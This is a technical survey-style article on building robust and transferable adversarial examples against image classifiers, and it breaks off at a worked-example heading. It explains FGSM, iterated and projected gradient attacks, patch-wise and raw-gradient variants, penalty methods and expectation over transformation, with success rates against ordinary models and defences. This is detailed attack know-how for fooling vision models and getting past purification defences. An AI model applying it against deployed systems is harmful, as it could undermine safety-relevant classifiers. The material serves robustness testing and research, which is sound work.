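# Techniques for making adversarial examples robust and transferable across models

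## What robust and transferable adversarial examples are, and why ordinary ones fail

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, although a person would notice little or no difference. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) shifted the colour values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. Speech recognisers, text classifiers and malware detectors have the same weakness, but most of the research concerns images.

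Most adversarial examples are brittle. They often stop fooling a model once they are printed and photographed or saved as compressed files, and they often fail against a different model. An adversarial example is called robust if it still works after such changes, and transferable if it also fools models other than the one used to build it. (A robust *model* is one that resists adversarial examples.) Three techniques aim at these properties: limiting the size of the alteration, averaging over random changes to the input, and penalizing roughness.

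### Terms

Let $x$ be the original input, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the perturbation, or change, the attacker adds, so the altered input is $x+\delta$. A budget $\epsilon$ caps the size of $\delta$. Most work on images measures that size by the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 16/255 therefore lets each value change by at most 16 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

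A classifier $f$ assigns a probability to each possible label. Its loss, $L(f(x),y)$, is a number for how badly those probabilities fit the correct label; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of $y$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y).$$

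The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change the image. It has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes all the entries in one pass.

This kind of attack is untargeted because any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label instead.

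Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights, which an attacker has in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker has at most the model's outputs. Some black-box attacks send the model many queries and work from the scores or labels it returns. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the example on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and then gives it to the victim model without querying the victim first. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) defines the strict form, in which the attacker does not tune the example further before giving it to the victim.

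The success rate of an untargeted attack is the share of examples that the victim gets wrong. For a targeted attack, it is the share that the victim gives the attacker's chosen label. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a "fooling rate", the share of examples that fool the victim among those that already fooled the surrogate. If 500 of 1,000 examples fool the surrogate, and the victim errs on 250 of those and 50 of the others, the success rate is 30% and the fooling rate is 50%.

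### Two gradient-sign attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

The sign function reduces each gradient entry to $+1$ or $-1$, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss.

They explain why this works with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the sum by $w^\top\delta$. If every entry of $\delta$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its weight, the change is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of input values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes too small to see one by one can add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same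 size changes the output much less because its contributions mostly cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues held that neural networks are close enough to linear for the argument to apply to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this from a direct test. Many networks are piecewise linear, so one can count the linear pieces along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The two ends lay on different pieces, and the adversarial direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. FGSM still works, but the result weakens the linear explanation for it. It also suggests that one step is often not enough because the gradient at $x$ may poorly predict the loss some distance away.

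The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this iterated version, now usually called I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x,\qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x_t),y)\big)\big\}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}$ moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit, and keeps it within the valid brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps of one brightness level each when $\epsilon$ was 16. They also made a targeted version that computes the loss for the label the model originally rated least likely and subtracts the step, so that the model might classify a dog as an aeroplane.

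### Failure when the input changes

Kurakin and colleagues then tested how many of these examples would still fool the classifier when photographed. They printed clean and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under normal indoor lighting, cropped the photos automatically and ran them through Inception-v3, the classifier they had used to build the examples. They measured the destruction rate. Among images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, this is the share that it labels correctly again after the transformation.

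At a perturbation budget of 16 levels, 12.5% of the one-step examples stopped fooling the model after being photographed, compared with 40.4% of the iterated ones and 72.2% of those aimed at the least likely label. Smaller perturbations failed more often, with rates of 61.1% for one-step examples and 71.7% for iterated ones at a budget of 2. Each experiment started from only 102 images, so individual figures are rough, but the one-step examples held up better than the iterated ones at all four budgets tested.

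Another experiment, on 1,000 images, used simpler image changes instead of a camera. Altering brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and ordinary iterated examples, whereas blur, added noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80–90% of the examples from iterative methods. This is plausibly because a change in brightness mostly preserves the pattern of differences between neighbouring pixels, while blur and compression erase it.

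The problem looks more severe in some set-ups than in others. Kurakin and colleagues pointed the camera roughly straight at the page and stressed how many examples survived. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) varied the distance between camera and object and found that this severely disrupted most attacks. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) tested printouts of six images. Printing destroyed the ordinary one-step and iterated perturbations, and the classifier recognised the photographed images correctly.

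### Failure on another model

The most useful figures on transfer come from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. The test set holds 1,000 images in the style of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. The surrogate is ResNet-50 unless an attack requires otherwise. The budget is 16/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm. Untargeted attacks take 10 steps of 1.6/255, and targeted attacks take 300 steps. These choices are customary. *IDATA* (2026) calls the image set a standard benchmark for transferability, and *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a budget of 16/255 with 10 iterations as conventional.

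Wang and colleagues test on eight ordinarily trained models and five defences. Four of the models are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The other four are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how the patches relate, or hybrids of the two designs. One defence is an adversarially trained model, meaning that its training data included adversarial examples. Another, randomised smoothing (RS), classifies many noisy copies of the input and chooses the most common label. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to remove the perturbation from the image before it is classified.

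The success rates of the two sign attacks, in per cent, are as follows.

| Tested on | FGSM (1 step) | I-FGSM (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 |
| Adversarially trained model | 40.0 | 39.7 |
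| HGD | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| RS | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| NRP | 53.1 | 42.3 |
| DiffPure | 15.8 | 8.7 |

The ten-step attack fools the surrogate almost every time, but the same images fool Inception-v3 in only 17.7% of cases and the vision transformer ViT in 7.5%. The single-step attack fools the surrogate only about half the time, yet it outperforms the ten-step attack on every other model in the table. It even fools VGG-16 more often than it fools the surrogate.

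The overall averages that Wang and colleagues print include the surrogate, which is one of the eight ordinary models. Over the seven unseen ordinary models alone, FGSM averages 28.5% and I-FGSM 19.6%. Both attacks score close to 40% on the adversarially trained model, but much of that is probably ordinary error, because adversarially trained models tend to lose accuracy on clean images and the success-rate formula does not exclude images that a model gets wrong without any perturbation.

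### Overfitting to one view and one model

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual explanation. A single-step attack "underfits" the surrogate because it uses a linear approximation of the loss, which becomes inaccurate over a large distance. The iterated attack "overfits" the surrogate because it greedily follows the local gradient into a poor local maximum of the surrogate's loss.

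In ordinary training, a model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data and then does badly on new data. An attack can overfit in a similar way, except that the weights stay fixed and the optimiser adjusts the pixels, which are 150,528 numbers for a 224 × 224 colour image. Its training set is one picture in one exact position, and it attacks only one network. Anything that raises the loss under those conditions goes into the perturbation, including patterns that depend on the exact pixel grid or on some quirk of that network's weights. A camera disturbs the pixel grid and other models lack the quirk, so on this view overfitting explains why the attack fails in both cases.

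Kurakin and colleagues got a result that fits this picture when they repeated the camera test with preselected images. The classifier had labelled each clean version correctly and given the attacked version a wrong label with at least 80% confidence. This selection lowered the one-step attack's destruction rate at a budget of 16 from 12.5% to 5.1%, but raised the iterated attack's from 40.4% to 60.0%. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" of pixel values, which the camera then breaks. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) found a similar gap in malware detection, where one-step examples built on a neural network transferred better to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, than examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of I-FGSM.

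Still, the comparison between one step and ten does not isolate overfitting, because the size of the perturbation also differs. With ten steps of 1.6/255, a pixel reaches the limit of 16/255 only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. FGSM moves practically every pixel to the limit in one step, so its perturbation is larger overall, which may explain some of its advantage on other models.

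The one-step attack does not always transfer better than the iterated one. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, examples built on Inception-v4 fooled Inception-v3 in 35.8% of cases with the iterated attack and 32.7% with a single step, although the single step did better on the other five victim models. This may be because the two Inception models are closely related. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between closely related architectures, which learn similar features, even when the perturbation relies on narrow details. The study also attributes poor transfer partly to the surrogate. Its maps of the pixels behind a classifier's decision showed that an ordinarily trained network relied on feather textures and patches of background. Adversarially trained surrogates relied on more general features, and examples built on them transferred more widely.

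*SoK* (2023), a critical review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, found that most transfer attacks improve with more iterations, so stopping early is not a general fix. It also found that some attacks do not improve, and that the attacker cannot know the best stopping point in advance. Many transfer attacks already include some guard against overfitting, such as momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step. Plain I-FGSM seems to transfer poorly less because of the number of steps than because every step uses the same view of the same model.

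### Who needs such examples

The main users of such examples are people who test a model or a defence, because ordinary examples can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose a defence compresses every image before classifying it. A tester might attack the bare classifier with I-FGSM, pass the results through the defence, and conclude that it works because most of them fail, as happened under JPEG compression in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment. Those examples would have failed in any pipeline that compresses images, so the test reveals little about how the defence would perform against an attacker who allowed for the compression.

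Researchers have made such misjudgements before. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, recount that a new attack broke defensive distillation, then the leading defence, within a year. Several defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 were soon found to depend on gradient masking: they hid useful gradients from the attacker without removing the underlying errors. These misjudgements came from testing with weak attacks in general, and fragile examples are only one kind of weak attack. But transfer is particularly useful for testing defences that mask gradients, because an example built on a surrogate needs no gradients from the defended model.

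How robust a defence appears can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, HGD, an image-cleaning defence, lets through 5.9% of the adversarial examples made with I-FGSM, but 98.1% of those made with the strongest untargeted attack using the same surrogate and budget.

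## Setting a size limit on the perturbation and enforcing it by projection

Without a size limit, an attacker could replace the panda in the image with a gibbon. The limit defines which changes count as small. Projection enforces it by moving the perturbation back to the nearest permitted point whenever an optimisation step takes it past the limit.

### Norms, masks and the pixel range

Image attacks usually measure size by the $L_\infty$ norm or by the $L_2$ norm, which is the ordinary length of the perturbation as a vector:

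$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

An $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel value separately, while an $L_2$ limit caps only the combined size of the changes, which lets the attacker make many tiny changes or a few large ones.

A perturbation within an $L_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$ has an $L_2$ length of at most $\epsilon\sqrt n$, which it reaches when all $n$ values change by $\epsilon$. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt n$ is about 388. An $L_\infty$ limit of 16/255, or 0.0627, therefore allows an $L_2$ length of up to about 24.3. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) applies the same conversion to a limit of 3/255 and gets about 5. With only an $L_2$ limit of 24.3, an attacker could change about 590 values from black to full brightness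 and leave the rest unchanged.

Neither norm restricts where the change goes. To control the location, the attacker multiplies the perturbation entry by entry by a mask $m$, an array with a 1 wherever a change is allowed and a 0 everywhere else. For a printed sticker or patch, the mask usually replaces the $L_\infty$ limit, because the patch doesn't need to be invisible.

Every value of $x+\delta$ must also stay between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Common file formats store only 256 levels, so saving the image rounds each value. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, point out that rounding can undo an attack, and they round their images before testing. Rounding moves a value by at most half a level, so it is mainly a problem for perturbations of one or two levels.

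### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) alternates gradient steps with projections. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. (The name comes from descending on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.) If $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations and $\Pi_S$ is projection onto it, the update is

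$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(\delta_t+\alpha\, s_t\big).$$

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting perturbation $\delta_0$. I-FGSM starts from zero. PGD usually starts from a random point: the software library *Torchattacks* (2020) draws each value uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient $g_t$ of the loss at $x+\delta_t$.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ in direction $s_t$. Under an $L_\infty$ limit $s_t$ is $\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$, and under an $L_2$ limit it is $g_t/\|g_t\|_2$.
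4. Project the result back onto the permitted set.
5. Repeat from step 2 until $T$ steps are done.

The norm used for the limit determines the step direction. The formulas in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) show that the sign step raises a linear approximation of the loss more than any other step of the same $L_\infty$ size, because every value can move by the full amount without restricting the others. Among steps of equal $L_2$ length, a step along the gradient raises it most.

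Each constraint has its own projection.

| Constraint | Projection |
|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ limit | $\delta_i \leftarrow \min(\max(\delta_i,-\epsilon),\epsilon)$ |
| $L_2$ limit | $\delta \leftarrow \delta\cdot\min(1,\ \epsilon/\lVert\delta\rVert_2)$ |
| Mask | $\delta_i \leftarrow m_i\,\delta_i$ |
| Pixel range | $\delta_i \leftarrow \min(\max(x_i+\delta_i,0),1)-x_i$ |

Projecting the perturbation $\delta=(0.09,\,-0.02,\,0.05)$ onto an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.031, roughly 8/255, gives $(0.031,\,-0.02,\,0.031)$. The projection reduces the first and third values to the limit and leaves the second unchanged. The first value was nearly twice the third and now equals it, and the vector's direction has changed by about 20 degrees.

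An $L_2$ limit restricts the perturbation's length, which here is $\sqrt{0.0081+0.0004+0.0025}\approx0.105$. To meet a limit of 0.05, projection multiplies every value by the limit divided by the length, or about 0.477, which gives about $(0.043,\,-0.010,\,0.024)$. This shortens the perturbation without changing its direction.

Clipping to the pixel range can shrink the perturbation further. If the first pixel value of the original image were 0.98, it could rise by only 0.02, and the $L_\infty$ result would become $(0.02,\,-0.02,\,0.031)$. Clipping to the $L_\infty$ limit and then to the pixel range gives the nearest point that satisfies both. After an $L_2$ projection, clipping to the pixel range may not give the nearest such point, but the result still satisfies the $L_2$ limit. The original image lies inside the pixel range, so clipping can only shrink the change to each pixel.

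Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The final losses were very similar, although the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted region. Someone testing a model directly can therefore find about as high a loss with a few runs as with thousands. This seems to be a drawback for transfer, because if many different perturbations raise the surrogate's loss equally, the loss is little help in predicting which of them would fool another model.

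### When the limit binds

In many transfer experiments, projection onto the $L_\infty$ limit has no effect. If an attack starts from the clean image and takes $T$ sign steps of size $\epsilon/T$, each value changes by at most $\epsilon$. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* that many iterated attacks use this setting and so need no clipping to the limit. The untargeted attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues also use it, with ten steps of 1.6 levels and a limit of 16. Values may still need clipping to the valid pixel range. Projection can be needed after a random start, because a value that begins 10 levels above its clean value passes the limit after four upward steps.

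The benchmark's targeted attacks take 300 steps of the same size. Without projection, a pixel value could change by up to 480 levels, thirty times the budget. If the gradient for that pixel value keeps the same sign, the value reaches the limit at the tenth step, and projection cancels the other 290 steps.

Clipping also discards information about how long the gradient has pushed each pixel value in one direction. Suppose the gradient has pushed one value upwards for 200 steps and another for ten. Both are now at the limit of +16, and one downward step moves both to +14.4, although the evidence for keeping the first one high was far stronger. An $L_2$ projection loses less of this information because it preserves the proportions among values, though each rescaling shrinks the contribution of earlier steps.

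### Sign steps against unsigned steps

The sign function also discards information, since it treats a gradient entry of 0.001 like one of 10. Stepping along the raw gradient and clipping as usual avoids this loss, but it weakened the attack when Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Rethinking PGD Attack* on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. After seven steps, the model still classified 44.5% of images correctly under the raw-gradient attack, compared with 43.2% under the sign attack.

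The reason seems to be that fewer pixel values reach the limit with raw gradients. After those seven steps, 86.9% of values had reached the limit with sign steps and 59.1% with raw gradients, which left many values near zero. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, describe attack gradients as very large in a few pixels and small in most, so a raw step changes a few values a lot and the rest very little. These counts of pixel values are better evidence than the theorem Yang and colleagues also offer, in which the possible gain from a step grows with the size of the change. The theorem gives only an upper bound, proved for a network with one hidden layer, so it does not show that larger changes gain more.

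Their own remedy, which they call raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps two versions of the perturbation. The hidden version $\delta$ is never clipped, and the clipped version $\Pi(\delta)$ serves only to compute the gradient:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\alpha\,\nabla_\delta L\big(f(x+\Pi(\delta_t)),y\big).$$

The attacker clips $\delta$ once more at the end. A value that the gradient has pushed far past the limit now needs an equally strong push to come back, so the attack keeps information about earlier gradients that clipping would erase. The only extra requirement is memory to store one more perturbation.

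The gain is small on the surrogate, where it shrinks as the number of steps grows, and larger on other models. Yang and colleagues built examples from ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50, with ten steps and a budget of 16/255, and measured these success rates in per cent.

| Victim | Sign steps | Raw gradient, clipped | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.6 | 42.8 | 81.1 |
| VGG-19 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 80.6 |
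| Inception-v3 | 44.0 | 35.0 | 54.6 |
| PreActResNet-18 (robust) | 34.0 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| WideResNet-50 (robust) | 15.0 | 19.1 | 19.6 |
| ResNet-50 (robust) | 22.0 | 26.8 | 27.5 |

Dropping the sign while still clipping at every step makes the attack up to 35 points weaker on ordinary models but about four or five points stronger on robust ones. RGD does best in every row. Its lead over sign steps probably doesn't come from a larger perturbation, because RGD left fewer values at the limit in the CIFAR-10 experiment (70.6% against 86.9%). However, Yang and colleagues did not report the $L_2$ size of the transferred examples.

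Other work also suggests that the sign step is a convenience and that better steps exist. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) replaces it in several existing attacks and reports untargeted black-box gains of 9.5% on average and 27.5% at most. I-FGS²M keeps the sign but weights each step by the size of the gradient entry. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, it raises the average over the seven unseen ordinary models from 19.6% for I-FGSM to 25.0%, but the momentum attack MI-FGSM, which keeps the plain sign, reaches 34.3%.

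### Passing the excess to neighbouring pixels

Gao and colleagues reuse the excess that clipping removes from each pixel value. Their patch-wise attack, PI-FGSM, spreads it to the surrounding pixels. They reason that different networks rely on different parts of an object, but that the pixels each network relies on tend to cluster. A perturbation made of patches should therefore overlap more often than scattered dots with the pixels an unseen model uses.

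The attack first enlarges the steps so that there is an excess to pass on. The step size is $\beta\epsilon/T$, where $\beta$ is an amplification factor. In their main experiments $\beta$ and $T$ are both 10, so each step is as large as the whole budget. The attack keeps a running total $a$ of all its updates. At each step it adds the new sign step to the total and computes the excess,

$$C=\max(|a|-\epsilon,\,0)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(a).$$

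It then spreads $C$ with a small averaging filter $W$ that has a zero at its centre and equal weights around it. With a 3 × 3 filter, a value with an excess of 8 levels contributes 1 level to each of its eight neighbours. Only the direction of the sum counts in the end, because the attack takes its sign and multiplies it by a fixed amount $\gamma$:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t+\beta\tfrac{\epsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)+\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(W*C)\big\}.$$

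The asterisk stands for sliding the filter across the image. The method also adds the spread excess to the running total, and the final clipping still enforces the limit.

Wang and colleagues ran PI-FGSM and MI-FGSM under the same settings, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. PI-FGSM does not use momentum, so the comparison is between two separate techniques. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

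| Victim | MI-FGSM (momentum) | PI-FGSM (patch-wise) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9 | 74.9 | +17.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4 | 59.2 | +5.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4 | 57.9 | +20.5 |
| ViT | 14.5 | 16.3 | +1.8 |
| PiT | 22.5 | 16.9 | −5.6 |
| Visformer | 26.2 | 25.3 | −0.9 |
| Swin | 28.1 | 20.6 | −7.5 |
| Adversarially trained model | 40.6 | 42.1 | +1.5 |
| HGD | 17.9 | 35.3 | +17.4 |
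| RS | 27.4 | 35.0 | +7.6 |
| NRP | 58.5 | 60.1 | +1.6 |
| DiffPure | 13.3 | 38.3 | +25.0 |

The gains are large on two of the convolutional networks and on two of the defences that clean the image first. A coarse pattern plausibly survives cleaning better than a fine one. Gao and colleagues reported something similar for DenseNet-161, for which they had to shrink the images from 299 to 224 pixels a side. Attack success on that model rose by up to 17.2 points, which they attributed to the patches reducing the effect of resizing.

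PI-FGSM either helps little or makes the attack less effective on the transformers and the hybrid. Gao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so they could not have observed this.

PI-FGSM's gains are harder to interpret because its perturbation is probably larger overall than that of an attack with small steps. Its steps are as large as the budget, so they move nearly every value to the limit at once. Gao and colleagues compared it with an attack that only enlarged the steps and found that passing on the excess added a good deal to the success rate, but they did not hold the $L_2$ size fixed.

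The best filter size also depended on the victim model. It was 3 × 3 for ordinary models, 7 × 7 for one family of adversarially trained models, and 21 × 21 for another family of defences when the surrogate was an ordinary model. An attacker who does not know the victim cannot choose the best size for it.

Adding momentum to the patch-wise attack PI-FGSM has mixed results. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 58.6% to 63.0% but lowered it on DenseNet-161 from 61.7% to 59.0%. Gao and colleagues left momentum out when attacking defended models because it could reduce the success rate.

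### A penalty instead of a limit

An attacker can also discourage large perturbations without forbidding them, by adding their size to the quantity being minimised. The best-known attack of this kind, by Carlini and Wagner, solves

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+C\,h(x+\delta),$$

where $h$ falls as the model moves towards a wrong answer and stops falling at a chosen margin of confidence. The original work on averaging over transformations likewise penalised distance, which it measured in a colour space.

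Projection guarantees that the perturbation stays within the size limit at every step, but not that the model will err. A penalty guarantees neither. If $C$ is too small, the optimiser keeps the perturbation tiny and the model still answers correctly. If $C$ is too large, the model errs but the perturbation is larger than necessary. A well-tuned penalty produces a perturbation close to the smallest that works, which is useful for measuring how near an image lies to a model's decision boundary.

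No single weight $C$ suits all images, so the attacker has to search for the best value for each image and rerun the optimisation for every value tried, which takes a lot of computation. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) recorded the best $C$ for each image in MNIST and found values from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a 65,000-fold range. Adversarially trained models often needed higher values than ordinary ones.

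One attack replaces the penalty on perturbation size with a projection whose limit changes as the attack proceeds. After each step, it rescales the perturbation to a set $L_2$ length. It shortens that length slightly for the next step if the model misclassifies the perturbed image, and lengthens it slightly otherwise. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack took under 10 minutes, compared with more than 35 hours for the Carlini–Wagner attack, partly because it used about a hundredth as many iterations. It also did better in the paper's untargeted tests.

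An attacker who wants an example to transfer seldom wants the smallest perturbation. An example that has only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary has little margin if another model's boundary lies elsewhere. Raising the confidence setting in the Carlini–Wagner attack can add some margin, but it makes the perturbation larger. A fixed budget with projection is simpler here, and it lets readers compare attacks at the same stated limit.

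### How the size of the perturbation affects transfer

*Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) found that $L_\infty$ versions of an attack fooled other models more often than $L_2$ or $L_1$ versions, using examples built on two older convolutional networks, LeNet and AlexNet. (The $L_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes.) Many of the $L_\infty$ examples also scored lower on structural similarity, an index of how closely an altered image resembles the original. The $L_\infty$ attacks may have transferred better because they changed the images more.

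*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared a single sign step with a single step along the unsigned gradient, at roughly equal overall size. When the root-mean-square change per pixel value was about 23 levels, victim models classified the examples from the sign step more accurately, so the unsigned step transferred better. This agrees with the later work on unsigned steps and suggests that the sign step succeeds partly because it makes a large total change within an $L_\infty$ limit.

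Chen and colleagues tested the effect of total size more broadly, with seven optimisation methods, four surrogates and nine victims. All attacks had the same $L_\infty$ limit of 16 levels, and each stopped once it reached the same loss on the surrogate. They measured the root-mean-square change, which is the $L_2$ length divided by $\sqrt n$ and equals 16 when every value changes by the full limit. PGD typically reached about 7 and its momentum version about 12. On a 224 × 224 image, these are $L_2$ lengths of about 10.7 and 18.3. Methods that produced larger changes generally transferred better. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded a larger change improved transfer for every method.

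When Chen and colleagues stopped every attack at a root-mean-square change of 15, the differences between methods almost disappeared. They conclude that several well-known attacks transfer better partly because they change the image more, which also makes the change easier to see. Their results support the suspicion that FGSM beats I-FGSM on unseen models partly because it makes larger changes. The test is not decisive, though, because a root-mean-square change of 15 under a limit of 16 forces nearly every pixel value to change by close to the limit, so the attacks could differ in little except which values they raised and which they lowered. The test also compared only optimisation methods, so it does not show that other techniques gain through size alone.

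Raising the limit has a clearer effect. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, doubling it from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the success rate of sign steps from 54.5% to 77.6% on DenseNet-121 and from 29.0% to 44.0% on Inception-v3, but only from 12.1% to 15.0% on the robust WideResNet-50.

Petrov and Hospedales tested much higher limits. They built FGSM examples on an ensemble of two VGG networks with a very large perturbation, then clipped the images to a series of limits. The average error rate over all their models, including the surrogates, was 49% at a limit of 10 levels, 63% at 20, 77% at 40 and 90% at 70. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 levels added 14 points, but the last ten levels added only 3, while the noise in the images kept growing.

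## Averaging over random transformations so that an example survives them

An attacker who knows roughly how an image will change before it reaches the classifier can include those changes in the optimisation instead of allowing a larger perturbation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom et al., 2018) introduced this method as expectation over transformation (EOT). It searches for one perturbation that works on average over many randomly rotated, shifted or relit copies of the input.

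### Objective and procedure

Let $\tau$ be a transformation, such as a rotation by 10 degrees, and let $\mathcal D$ be the probability distribution of the transformations that may occur. The classifier never receives $x+\delta$ itself, only $\tau(x+\delta)$. A targeted attack with chosen label $y'$ therefore solves

$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log P(y'\mid\tau(x+\delta))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mathcal D}\big[d(\tau(x+\delta),\tau(x))\big]<\epsilon,$$

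where $\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mathcal D}$ is the average over $\mathcal D$ and $d$ measures distance. An untargeted attack maximises the average loss for the correct label instead.

The constraint compares the two images after the transformation because people see the transformed versions. Athalye and colleagues replaced the constraint in their experiments with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ and measured distance in LAB, a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look about equally different to a person. EOT works just as well with an $L_\infty$ limit and projection.

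To climb this objective, the attacker needs the gradient of an average, which equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb E_\tau\big[L(f(\tau(x+\delta)),y)\big]=\mathbb E_\tau\big[\nabla_\delta L(f(\tau(x+\delta)),y)\big]\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\delta L(f(\tau_k(x+\delta)),y).$$

For a finite list of transformations, the average is a weighted sum, so its derivative is the weighted sum of the derivatives. For a continuous range, the average is an integral, and exchanging it with the derivative requires mild smoothness conditions. The distribution of transformations must also not depend on $\delta$, since otherwise the derivative would contain a further term for the changing probabilities. This condition holds for a photographed object if the pattern on it doesn't affect where the camera is placed.

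The attacker can't compute the average over every possible rotation, but can draw $K$ rotations at random and average the loss gradients under them. This estimate is unbiased but varies from draw to draw.

Each gradient has to pass back through both the classifier and the transformation. Rotation, rescaling, translation and added brightness all have the form $\tau(x)=Ax+b$, with a matrix $A$ and a constant $b$, so the backward pass multiplies the classifier's gradient by the transpose of $A$. For a translation, this moves each gradient entry back to the pixel it came from.

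The procedure is that of PGD, except that the attacker computes the gradient at each step as follows.

1. Draw $K$ new transformations at random from $\mathcal D$.
2. Apply each one to the current image $x+\delta$.
3. Compute the loss for each result and differentiate it with respect to $\delta$.
4. Average the $K$ gradients.

Each step takes about $K$ times as much computation as a step of an ordinary attack. Drawing new transformations at every step keeps that computation down. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) modified an earlier method, which chose all its transformations before optimisation, to use a new batch at every step. Over 3,000 steps, a batch of 32 supplies 96,000 different transformations. Batches of 32 and 256 gave similar results.

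### A worked example with four pixels

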